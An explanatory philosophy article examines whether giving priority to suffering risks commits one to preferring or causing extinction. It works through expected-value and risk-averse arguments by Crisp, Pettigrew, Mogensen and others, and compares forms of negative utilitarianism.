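# Does giving priority to suffering risks lead to endorsing extinction?

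## What are suffering risks, and what does it mean to endorse extinction?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering that has existed on Earth. Some philosophers and researchers hold that preventing such outcomes should come before most other efforts to shape the long-term future. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on the problem. Critics object that if avoiding vast suffering matters most, a universe with nobody in it looks like the safest outcome, so anyone who reasons this way should apparently welcome the end of life. Whether that follows depends on what "priority" and "endorsing extinction" mean, and people often use both terms loosely.

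### S-risks and extinction risks

Max Daniel gave the usual definition of an s-risk in a 2017 talk. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group then called the Foundational Research Institute, based its *S-risks* on that talk. Daniel started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's map of risks, which classifies them by scope (how many beings a bad outcome would affect) and severity (how bad it would be for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Torture for the rest of one's life is arguably more severe. Human extinction would affect every future generation and remove everything valuable from their prospects. An s-risk exceeds extinction in both scope and severity, since it could involve sentient beings across the universe and would add a great deal that is bad as well as removing what is good.

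For this reason Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks. "Existential risk" is Bostrom's term for a risk that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. "Extinction risk" is a narrower term for the risk that humanity dies out.

An outcome can count as an s-risk even if most of what it contains is good. Daniel's example is a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. It contains suffering on an astronomical scale, though some people would call it a success overall because they think the happiness outweighs the suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, also counts such mixed futures as s-risks. Calling a future an s-risk therefore doesn't imply that it is worse than no future at all. That judgment also requires a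 view about whether happiness can make up for suffering.

Even if s-risks are the worst risks, they are not necessarily the top priority. Daniel himself rejected that inference because priority also depends on how likely a risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already working on it. Estimates of likelihood differ. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by artificial intelligence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours gives a similar guess as part of its reason for concentrating on extinction. These events have no precedent, so there is no track record against which to check the estimates.

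### Three ways an s-risk could come about

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by their cause.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of the most efficient way to get something else. Those responsible either do not care about the suffering or are unwilling to use a less efficient method to reduce it. Factory farming has this structure. According to the *Beginner's guide*, producers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, yet Baumann does not class even this as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. An example that would qualify is a future civilisation that runs enormous numbers of simulated minds for research, where those minds can suffer and sparing them would slow the work down.

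In an agential s-risk, someone intends the harm. One possibility Baumann gives is a dictator with very advanced technology who punishes his enemies on a vast scale and never has to stop. Others include sadism, hatred between groups, and wars in which one side threatens the worst outcome it can think of to make the other yield.

A natural s-risk arises without any powerful agent. An example is wild animals on a great many planets, living with hunger, disease and predation as wild animals on Earth do now. If humans carried the animals there, Baumann would class the result as incidental. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the incidental and agential kinds because there is no sign that such life is common in the universe. They still matter to a discussion of extinction, because suffering that arises without humans would continue after human extinction.

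### Better outcomes and right actions

Anyone who calls an empty world better or worse than a populated one relies on an axiology, a theory of what is good or bad in itself and which outcomes are better than others. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, separates this from the question of what people ought to do. He assumes that the value of outcomes affects what people ought to do, but not that it is the only thing that does. Rights, promises and consent are obvious candidates for other relevant factors.

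Classical utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, with each counted equally. Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise total suffering, either as the only aim or with priority over increasing happiness. Suppose a policy would add 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. A classical utilitarian would approve because the net gain is 90, while a negative utilitarian would object because total suffering rises by 10. Mogensen notes that one can take negative utilitarianism as a theory of right action or only as a theory of value. This matters here because someone can accept the ranking of outcomes without accepting a duty to produce the top-ranked one by any available means.

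Extinction is an unusually hard case for all such theories because it affects who will exist and whether anyone will. According to the online textbook chapter *Population Ethics*, utilitarians agree that when the set of people is fixed, we should promote their total well-being.

Suffering-focused ethics is broader than negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* defends this family of views and explains that they share a strong priority for reducing suffering but otherwise differ widely. Some proponents think happiness is good in itself but doubt that it can compensate for extreme suffering. Others think we have a duty to help a person in agony but little or no duty to make an already happy person happier. Still others think that nothing is good in itself and that outcomes improve only when the bad things in them diminish.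 Critics who attribute this last view to all proponents misdescribe many of them.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Endorsing extinction" could mean several things, and it helps to lay them beside the view that supposedly leads there.

1. The priority claim: reducing s-risks deserves priority.
2. The ranking claim: an empty world, with no sentient beings now or later, would be better than the future we should expect.
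3. The no-effort claim: preventing extinction is not worth effort.
4. The action claim: someone should bring extinction about.

Suppose a council decides that preventing serious crashes on a dangerous mountain road comes before shortening journeys. The councillors who vote for this priority can still think the road well worth having. One of them, after reading the accident figures, might conclude that a closed road would be better than the traffic the town should expect next year. Even she could vote for repairs after a landslip, perhaps because they would make the road safer, or because closure would push lorries past the school. If she decides instead that repairs are a waste of money, she still has not said that someone should dynamite the bridge. The analogy understates the difference between opposing repairs and calling for destruction, because closing a road need not kill anybody.

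The case for giving s-risks priority is similarly independent. According to the *Beginner's guide*, it has generally relied on three premises: that we ought to focus on influencing the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering there is among our main responsibilities, and that the most effective way to do so is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. None of these compares a populated world with an empty one. The Center for Reducing Suffering goes further and describes avoiding astronomical suffering as common ground among almost all plausible value systems. That is right, but value systems can agree that such suffering is bad without agreeing that preventing it comes first. The *Beginner's guide* partly fills this gap by arguing that so few people work on s-risks that one more person might achieve a lot. Somebody who expects a splendid future could find that persuasive.

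The ranking claim needs a forecast as well as an axiology. Mogensen describes the survival of humanity as a kind of gamble, and the simplest way to value a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flourishing future has a probability of 90 per cent and a value of +100, that an s-risk outcome has a probability of 10 per cent and a value of −2,000, and that an empty world counts as zero. The expected value of survival is then

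0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−2,000) = −110,

which is below zero. A classical utilitarian who believed those figures would have to accept the ranking claim. Change the −2,000 to −500 and the total becomes +40, and the same person would have to reject it. Suffering-focused views make the ranking claim easier to reach, since they put more weight on the bad outcome or less on the good one, but the claim is not their private property.

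People also reach this view without considering s-risks. Mogensen cites the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life because coming into existence is always a net harm to the one who exists. Benatar's argument doesn't require suffering on an astronomical scale. Mogensen asks only whether the world would be better with no sentient life from now on, and sets aside whether it would have been better if life had never begun.

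On the no-effort claim, a person with Knutsson's priorities would support some proposals for preventing extinction and turn down others. Knutsson does not think a lifeless planet is a disaster, or would be one if it stayed lifeless. But he leaves room for work against extinction if it generally reduces the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least does not increase it. Preventing the worst wars could meet that condition.

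### Whose extinction, and by what means?

Humans could go extinct without leaving the world empty of sentient life. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic. Pathogens cross less easily between genetically distant species, so a disease that killed every human would be unlikely to kill off distantly related animals. Most of Earth's sentient inhabitants would therefore survive, because non-human animals have always greatly outnumbered us. Mogensen cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord on which engineered pandemics account for a fifth of the total risk of existential catastrophe this century.

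Digital minds could also succeed us. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions upon billions of digital minds, copied long ago from human brains and with much the same psychology. Humans might count as biologically extinct in that future, but it would be odd to call the world empty, and the minds in it could be miserable or happy. An argument that an empty world would be best therefore needs further premises about what would survive us to show that human extinction would be an improvement.

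How extinction comes about also matters. Knutsson distinguishes the process of dying out from the condition of being extinct, and points out that a person can think the process terrible without thinking the condition bad. He counts the deaths of billions of people as billions of personal disasters. Philosophers often remove this harm from their examples by stipulating that everyone vanishes at once, without pain or warning. Such examples test only what a theory implies about the condition. A real catastrophe would bring fear, injury and grief, and would kill people who wanted to live. A voluntary end, in which a last generation chose to have no children, would differ from both. Someone who says that the painless vanishing would be for the best is not thereby supporting a war or a plague. The calculation above, which assigned zero to the empty world, also left out the harm involved in bringing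 that world about.

### Where the charge comes from

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would favour using a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. More recently, Richard Yetter Chappell has urged philosophers not to "valorize the void", meaning not to treat an empty world as being as good as a flourishing one, or better. In *Don't Void Your Pets* he criticises a way of thinking that stresses moral negatives, neglects positive value and so leads people to see non-existence as an ideal.

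Chappell's complaint applies only to someone who thinks an empty world is at least as good as a flourishing one. This is stronger than the ranking claim listed above, which a pessimist can accept just by preferring an empty world to the risky future she expects. Smart's objection applies only to someone who accepts the action claim, because it is about using the weapon. A critic who brings either charge against people who prioritise s-risks must therefore show that the priority claim leads at least to the ranking claim, and also to the action claim before accusing them of wanting anyone to cause extinction.

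## How does the argument from suffering risks to extinction run?

Fleming (2022), in *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, gives a very short version of the argument. Humanity threatens to cause astronomical suffering, especially with more advanced technology, so we ought to go extinct now to avoid that risk, for the sake of the beings who would suffer. Fleming posted this on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, as one of six arguments he thought deserved checking. He did not endorse it. His version leaves out most of the steps, and the full argument has four premises.

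1. If humanity survives, there is some chance that astronomical suffering will follow.
2. That suffering counts for so much that the expected value of survival is below zero.
3. Extinction would leave nothing bad behind, so its value is zero.
4. We should prefer the prospect with the higher value.

The conclusion is that we should prefer extinction to survival.

"Prefer" here could mean judging a prospect better or choosing it when we can. A juror, for example, may think it would be better if the defendant went free and still vote to convict. In the first sense, premise 4 is close to trivial, and the conclusion is only that an empty world would be better than the future we should expect. In the second sense, the conclusion is about what people should do, and premise 4 becomes a moral claim that many people reject.

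### Who rejects which premise?

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, because that would require showing that no such future can happen. Optimists instead say that the chance of such a future is tiny, which is a reason to doubt premise 2.

People who think happiness matters as much as suffering mostly object to premise 2. A classical utilitarian who expects the future to go well will say that the likely happiness outweighs the small chance of horrific suffering. Chappell's complaint that some philosophers neglect positive value also applies here, since ignoring happiness can easily make survival look bad.

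Several people who replied to Fleming challenged premise 3. One asked whether alien civilisations would take over the resources that humans would have used. Another pointed out that species would go on evolving without us and might suffer more than anything alive today. The argument assumes that extinction would leave less suffering behind, but whether it would is largely an empirical question.

Some critics of premise 4 may accept all the earlier premises. Knutsson (2022) starts from the view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence, and asks which acts affecting extinction are permissible for someone who holds that view. He argues that many moderate acts, such as decisions about how much to spend on colonising space, are permissible. His question makes sense only if ranking extinction as less bad does not already settle which acts are permissible.

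Handfield's *A good exit* offers a different reason to resist premise 4. It argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial. They arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, much as a parent's reasons to help her own child arise from their relationship. Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour hastening the end eventually, and thinks our descendants will probably face a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two. If partial reasons carry weight, those descendants could be justified in carrying on even though an impartial observer would rank the empty world higher.

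### Working the sum

Premise 2 is a claim about a quantity, so it helps to write the quantity down. Suppose humanity survives. Let q be the chance of an s-risk outcome and S the amount of suffering in it. Let w be the weight that a unit of this suffering gets compared with a unit of happiness, and let G be the value of the future if no s-risk outcome occurs. Then

value of survival = (1 − q)G − wqS.

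Extinction has some value E, and the argument needs the value of survival to be lower than E. Premise 3 sets E at 0.

With invented figures of q = 0.1, G = 50 and S = 100, the good future contributes 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the suffering subtracts 0.1 × 100 = 10 for each unit of weight given to it.

- With w = 1, survival is worth 45 − 10 = 35.
- With w = 4.5, it is worth 45 − 45 = 0.
- With w = 10, it is worth 45 − 100 = −55.

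Someone who gives suffering double weight would therefore still value survival at 25, well above extinction. On these figures, she would reach premise 2 only if she counted suffering more than four and a half times as heavily as happiness.

The weight and the amount of suffering appear in the formula only as a product. If S were 450 instead of 100, survival would be worth nothing even to someone who gave suffering no extra weight. We therefore can't tell from a negative total whether someone has an unusual morality or just a grim view of how bad things could get.

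The formula also puts extra weight only on suffering in the s-risk outcome, although a good future contains suffering too. Suppose G = 50 is 80 units of happiness minus 30 of ordinary suffering. Someone who triples the weight of all suffering must value that future at 80 − 90 = −10, so she would rank extinction above survival even if s-risks were impossible. The argument depends on s-risks only if the extra weight applies only to extreme or astronomical suffering, or is too small to make the good future's value negative. On the other hand, the formula treats the s-risk outcome as containing no happiness, so for anyone who thinks happiness counts, it makes survival look somewhat worse than it should.

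These figures also show how the priority claim differs from the ranking claim. With w at 1, cutting q by one percentage point is worth 1.5, because it replaces a 1 per cent chance of −100 with a 1 per cent chance of +50. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 0.35, a hundredth of the value of survival. If both cuts take the same resources and extinction is otherwise unlikely, a person with no special concern for suffering should work on s-risks first, even though she would still think survival much better than an empty world.

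One can conclude that survival has negative value by giving suffering more weight, assuming the bad outcome is more likely, or changing the rule for combining probabilities with values.

### More weight on suffering, and Crisp's hour of torture

Some moral theories set w high, and others hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering, in which case no finite w is high enough. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, written for a general audience, the Oxford moral philosopher Roger Crisp (2021) tries to show why somebody might think this. He imagines an asteroid that will make life on Earth impossible unless you deflect it. Most people would say that you obviously should. Crisp thinks it is not obvious, because survival would bring a huge amount of suffering to humans and to the non-human animals who vastly outnumber them. He cites an estimate, which its makers call conservative,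 that one quadrillion people are still to come.

Crisp compares the good and the bad using a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you judge the value of an outcome by imagining that you go through all the experiences in it yourself. Crisp says that if God offered him the chance to live through every pleasure and pain that will ever occur if life continues, he would refuse. The test favors survival in one respect, because it lets one person collect all the joy that might make up for the agony, whereas in the actual world the person in agony often gets none of it. But someone might refuse out of dread of so much pain, without judging that the whole would be bad.

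Crisp then questions the assumption that enough of any good can balance any evil. Suppose the Devil offers you a choice between a year of the worst agony imaginable and a barely perceptible headache that lasts much longer. Some people would choose the headache however long it lasted, perhaps even for eternity. For them, no amount of mild pain is as bad as the agony. Crisp asks whether, similarly, no amount of pleasure might be enough to balance agony. His example is a choice between immediate non-existence and an hour of torture by electric shock followed by some period of pleasure and other goods.

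Most of us have never been tortured, and Crisp thinks this makes us poor judges of how bad such pain is. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, concluded that he could not convey the pain to anyone else. Harriet Martineau, who suffered severe pain from a tumour, wrote during a remission that she could not retain the memory of it. Crisp concludes that a reasonable person could think no quantity of good things would make up for one hour of such pain. If that view is correct, he says, it suggests that letting the asteroid hit would be best.

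The testimony supports giving agony more weight than comfortable people usually give it, but it is much weaker evidence that the weight is unlimited. If we have been underestimating how bad torture is by a factor of ten, we should multiply our estimate by ten, and happiness could still outweigh a small enough chance of torture. The headache example doesn't show that the weight is unlimited either, because it compares one pain with another. Somebody could agree that no number of headaches equals a year of agony and still think that a long and happy life could make up for an hour of agony. It would help to know whether torture survivors think their later lives made up for the pain, but Crisp reports only what they say about describing and remembering it.

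Crisp's argument also makes very little use of s-risks. Torture happens now, and any long human future will almost certainly contain more of it. If one hour of torture outweighs every good, the chance of a bad outcome is close to 1, even without speculating about suffering on a cosmic scale. Crisp also builds most of premise 3 into his example by choosing an asteroid that ends all life on Earth. He asks whether to prevent an extinction that is already on its way, and letting extinction happen is easier to accept than causing it.

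Crisp quotes a stronger remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that if we had an adequate idea of the suffering in the world and really guided our actions by it, "surely we would annihilate the planet if we could". Crisp himself says only that extinction might be good, not that it would be, and that the question deserves much more attention than it has received.

### A worse forecast with ordinary weights

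A classical utilitarian can also accept premise 2 if her forecast is grim enough. In the earlier gamble on survival, with w = 1 and the other invented figures unchanged, survival is worth 50 − 150q, which is zero when q is one third and −10 when q is 0.4.

Some philosophers are pessimistic about the future for reasons that do not depend on unusual weights. Mogensen cites Todd May, who argues that human beings inflict so much torment on animals, with so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be morally desirable. This argument makes the ordinary continuation of present life look bad, so in the formula it lowers G as much as it raises q. Derek Parfit was more hopeful. In the last book he published in his lifetime, he leaned towards the view that the good in all of history would outweigh the bad, because our descendants might make the future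 very good. Mogensen remarks that this is much weaker than saying they will.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure q, so a pessimist who argues this way cannot claim more confidence in the conclusion than she has in her forecast.

### Aversion to risk

The calculations so far have used expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Some decision theorists think a rational person may use another rule. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains why with the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under the usual rule she should take the gamble, because its expected value is 50, but Pettigrew thinks she could rationally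 choose the 49.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice. Mogensen (2024) sets out the calculation in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome. For each step up to the next better outcome, it adds the gain in value multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a probability of one half counts as one quarter, so the birdwatcher's gamble scores 25 and she should take the certain 49.

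With two outcomes the calculation is short. On the invented figures above, the worst outcome is −100, the better one is 50 and the chance of getting the better one is 0.9. The value of survival is therefore

−100 + r(0.9) × 150.

With r(p) = p this gives 35, as before. With r(p) = p² it gives −100 + 0.81 × 150 = 21.5, and with r(p) = p⁴ it gives about −1.6. The value of survival is now just below zero, even though w is still 1 and suffering therefore counts no more than happiness. This is because the person cares more about how badly things could turn out than about how well.

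Only a very cautious person would reach that result. Someone with r(p) = p⁴ would rather see 7 new species for certain than take an even chance of 100. She gives the worse half of her prospects fifteen times as much weight as the better half. Mogensen reports that Buchak suggests a ratio of five to one is already close to the limit of what is reasonable. Someone at that limit, with a risk function of the same general shape, would still value survival at about +14. So a reasonable aversion to risk isn't enough to support premise 2 when the chance of a good future is 90 per cent.

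### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew reaches the conclusion with much milder caution because he uses very different numbers. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and to improve the lives in it. He grants longtermists a good deal of optimism and a standard theory of value, on which the goodness of the world is total human pleasure minus total human pain.

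You have a large sum to give away. You could do nothing, donate to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve future lives, or donate to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Pettigrew distinguishes four futures and measures their value in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. The last column of the table below shows each future's weight under Buchak's rule if r(p) = p^1.5.

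| Future | Value | Probability if you do nothing | Weight for the risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

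A donation to either charity raises or lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities shift in proportion. Donating to the Happy Future Fund is much better by ordinary expected value. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one and exactly as good as the miserable one is bad, so a donation that makes both slightly more likely gains the equivalent of about a billion years of excellent life.

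For a risk-averse donor, the ranking reverses. The best and worst futures are both very unlikely, but their values are so large that they dominate the sum. The rule drastically reduces the weight given to the best outcome and slightly increases the weight given to the worst, so the miserable future gets almost five times the weight of the happy one. Pettigrew shows that for r(p) = p^k with k above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the Happy Future Fund. He calls this moderate risk aversion. It corresponds roughly to preferring 35 new species for certain to an even chance of 100.

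The conclusion holds for k of 1.5 or more, whatever the starting probability of extinction and whether the donation has a larger or smaller effect. Counting animals or digital minds too either changes nothing or strengthens the case for extinction, because longer futures would contain more beings who could suffer. Pettigrew also considers the possibility that art, science and philosophy add value beyond the pleasure they give. This favours the Happy Future Fund, because nothing similar adds to the badness of misery. At k = 1.5, the fund is the better choice if such goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5, but at k = 1.6 even a factor of 8 is not enough.

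He thinks that appealing to people's wish for humanity to continue does not help much, because people want it to continue in a good way, and a billion years of misery would frustrate that wish.

So far the advice applies only to risk-averse donors, but Pettigrew argues that it may apply to everyone. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous section. The climbers all agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get injured, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. Most people seem to be risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. A bold donor would then have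 to choose cautiously on their behalf, perhaps cautiously enough to support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value or the view that only outcomes matter. He is agnostic about which lesson to draw, and he does not ask anyone to send the money. His assumptions about value are strikingly ordinary, which matters for the argument from s-risks. He gives suffering no extra weight and assumes that misery is far less likely than happiness.

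### Must we adopt other people's caution?

Two published replies challenge the step from a conclusion about risk-averse donors to one about everyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*, 2024) explains the climbing case differently. On their explanation, the leader should turn back because people have a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This duty also fits cases that are difficult for Pettigrew's principle. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid that, because the patient might well be risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty explains our reactions more naturally than the principle does, not that the duty exists, and they conclude that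 these reactions give the principle little support.

They and Mogensen also use versions of the same puzzle. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer a certain small benefit to a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of that benefit, a 1 per cent chance of a large one and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both also prefer a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. Buchak's theory allows them to have both preferences. One policy gives Ann the certain benefit and Bob the 1 per cent chance of the large one. A second policy gives Ann the gamble and Bob the 2 per cent chance of the small benefit. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But one can arrange the chances so that, whatever happens, the two policies hand out the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which, so an impartial person who cares only about results should be indifferent between them.

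Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take the puzzle as evidence that people's preferences about risk do not reflect their best interest. If so, we have little reason to adopt those preferences when making decisions that affect those people, unless we act as their elected representatives or legal proxies. Mogensen instead argues that respect for Ann and Bob, if it matters, should lead us to choose the policy they both prefer. Someone who cares only about producing good outcomes has no reason to do that. Pettigrew's argument is meant to trouble such people, but it relies on an ideal of respect that they do not share.

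Mogensen reports Pettigrew's reply that we must justify to others only the risk function we use, not the whole choice. Evidence settles the probabilities and a theory of the good settles the values, but neither determines how cautious we should be, and other people's attitudes can. Mogensen is not persuaded. If the pursuit of good outcomes favours no particular risk function, he argues, somebody who recognises no other moral reasons should conclude that nothing does. He also thinks it would be a feeble excuse to tell Ann and Bob that the policy neither of them wanted was best by their own standard of caution, when the policy they did want scored just as well. This criticism seems right to me against the version of the argument meant for everyone, but it doesn't apply to a donor who is cautious on her own account.

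Future people make the principle even harder to apply. Mogensen points out that a person who exists in only some of the possible outcomes has no level of well-being in the others, so we can't work out how good the gamble is for her. Considering only people who will certainly exist would leave out nearly everyone who matters to the long-run future. Alternatively, we could work out how good the gamble is for each possible population, assuming that population exists, and then apply the risk rule again across populations. Mogensen gives a counterexample to this method, which he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Two gambles are identical except that one adds a person with a life worth living in one possible outcome. The gamble with the added person gets a lower score, 4.56 rather than 6.67, although the addition harms nobody.

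Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a related problem about choices that shape people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a child born in your turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in your settled thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude would favour having waited, while the bold child's would favour the earlier gamble, so Pettigrew's principle implies that whichever you do, you should have done the other. As Pettigrew says, his principle could avoid this problem if every possible population were cautious enough to favour the same choice. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will hold, and they think similar puzzles arise again when populations differ only in how cautious they are.

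### Is extinction the best way to avoid the worst?

This doesn't affect a donor who is risk-averse herself, since she can reach Pettigrew's conclusion without considering anyone else's attitude to risk. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have an objection that applies to her too. Even if avoiding a long miserable future matters most, she could work directly on possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, raising the chance of happy and middling futures is better than raising the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

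With the invented figures and r(p) = p⁴, survival was worth about −1.6. Halving the chance of the s-risk outcome, from 10 per cent to 5, raises that value to about 22, above the zero assigned to extinction. So even someone who accepts all four premises should not choose extinction if she can make survival safe enough. The argument omits this option, comparing extinction only with survival at the current odds.

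Pettigrew considers spending some of the money on improving the future, but he lets both charities do so equally, reasoning that the Quiet End Foundation could use its money in the same way. At k = 1.5 the Happy Future Fund then soon comes out ahead, while more cautious donors still favour the Quiet End Foundation over a wider range. Pettigrew does not make the comparison that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have in mind, between hastening extinction and a charity that only improves the future.

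Their objection depends on what people can achieve, and they admit that the threats are hard to remove permanently. They add that trying to hasten extinction could make a miserable future more likely, because voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation and violent attempts might leave survivors in a worse world. Pettigrew's foundation avoids that problem only because he stipulates that it works peacefully and painlessly.

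Risk aversion can also lead to a choice that a person worried about suffering would find perverse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 70 per cent chance that civilisations everywhere become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 per cent chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble for one planet scores −2, so a risk-averse person would prefer an empty planet, worth 0. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting us reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there. We would then go extinct anyway.

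Going extinct now scores −2 and leaves the other planet's chances unchanged, including a 30 per cent chance of dystopia. Waiting scores −15.5. It cuts the chance of dystopia there to 15 per cent, but it also halves the chance of utopia, and under the risk-weighted rule that loss outweighs the added safety. The risk-averse person would therefore choose immediate extinction, while someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would wait.

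## Which moral theories rank an empty world above a populated one?

Risk aversion can make an empty world attractive even to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. More often, people prefer an empty world because of their theory of value, and theories with similar names rank it differently. Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) sorts the forms of negative utilitarianism by how much more weight they give to suffering than to happiness.

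- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: both count, but no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: happiness can make up for lesser suffering, but once suffering passes a certain amount, no happiness is enough.
- Weak: both count, but suffering counts more, for example at a fixed exchange rate.

Ord treats each of these as a theory of right action that contains an axiology, or account of how good outcomes are. Only the axiologies matter for ranking worlds, and three test cases show how they differ. In the painless world, ten billion people flourish and nobody suffers. The mixed world adds a thousand people whose lives consist mostly of torture. For illustration, suppose each flourishing life is worth +50 and each tortured life −10,000. The third case is the actual world, including its animals and the future we should expect.

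The table compares each populated world with an empty one, assuming that nobody has to die to make the world empty.

| Theory | Painless world | Mixed world | Actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Better | Better | Disputed |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | Better | Better, unless suffering counts more than 50,000 times as much | Disputed, but more likely to be worse |
| Lexical threshold view | Better | Worse | Worse, unless the threshold is extremely high |
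| Lexical negative utilitarianism | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Equally good | Worse | Worse |
| Antifrustrationism | Equally good if no preference is frustrated, otherwise worse | Worse | Worse |
| The Asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Not better, and worse only on a further assumption | Not better, and possibly worse |
| Priority for suffering in our duties only | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

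### When happiness can make up for suffering

A classical utilitarian values the painless world at 500 billion and the empty one at zero. The mixed world loses only 10 million of the 500 billion, so it is also far better than the empty one. On this view, the absence of sentient life is a tragedy, and the remedy is the largest and happiest population possible. One essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) is by a former classical utilitarian who found this implication counterintuitive even while holding the view.

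The actual world is harder to judge. In a survey that Mogensen cites, 83.6 per cent of people said they were very happy or quite happy. But humans are a tiny minority of the beings who may be sentient. Around 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, along with hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants. A cod may produce a million young, nearly all of which die before they can reproduce. If such a short life typically contains more pain than pleasure, and if these animals feel much at all, the planet's total welfare could be negative. Biologists and philosophers disagree about both conditions.

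Ord uses the term "strong practically-negative" utilitarian for a classical utilitarian who thinks suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. He rejects that position but does not object to classical utilitarians who merely think that relieving suffering is often the most effective way to do good.

The mixed world contains so much happiness that weak negative utilitarians would have to multiply the suffering by more than 50,000 to make the total negative. A much smaller factor is enough where happiness and suffering are closer in size. Suppose everyone's life contains 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and everyone is glad to accept the suffering for the happiness. With a factor of 3, each life counts as 10 − 15 = −5, so a world full of such people is worse than an empty one. Ord thinks the main objection to every form of negative utilitarianism is that it can count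 such trade-offs as morally bad even when they benefit everyone affected. People make similar trade-offs when they go to the gym or run for the bus, because some discomfort is worth it to them.

He also doubts that the factor means anything, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other, and the theory becomes classical utilitarianism. If we measure both by how much they contribute to a person's well-being, the theory faces the objection about beneficial trade-offs. But classical utilitarians need a common scale too. In *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, Vinding (2020) argues that it is unclear in what sense pleasure is supposed to cancel out suffering, and what would justify saying that it does. If classical utilitarians can't explain their own one-to-one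 exchange rate, they are in a poor position to reject a three-to-one rate as meaningless.

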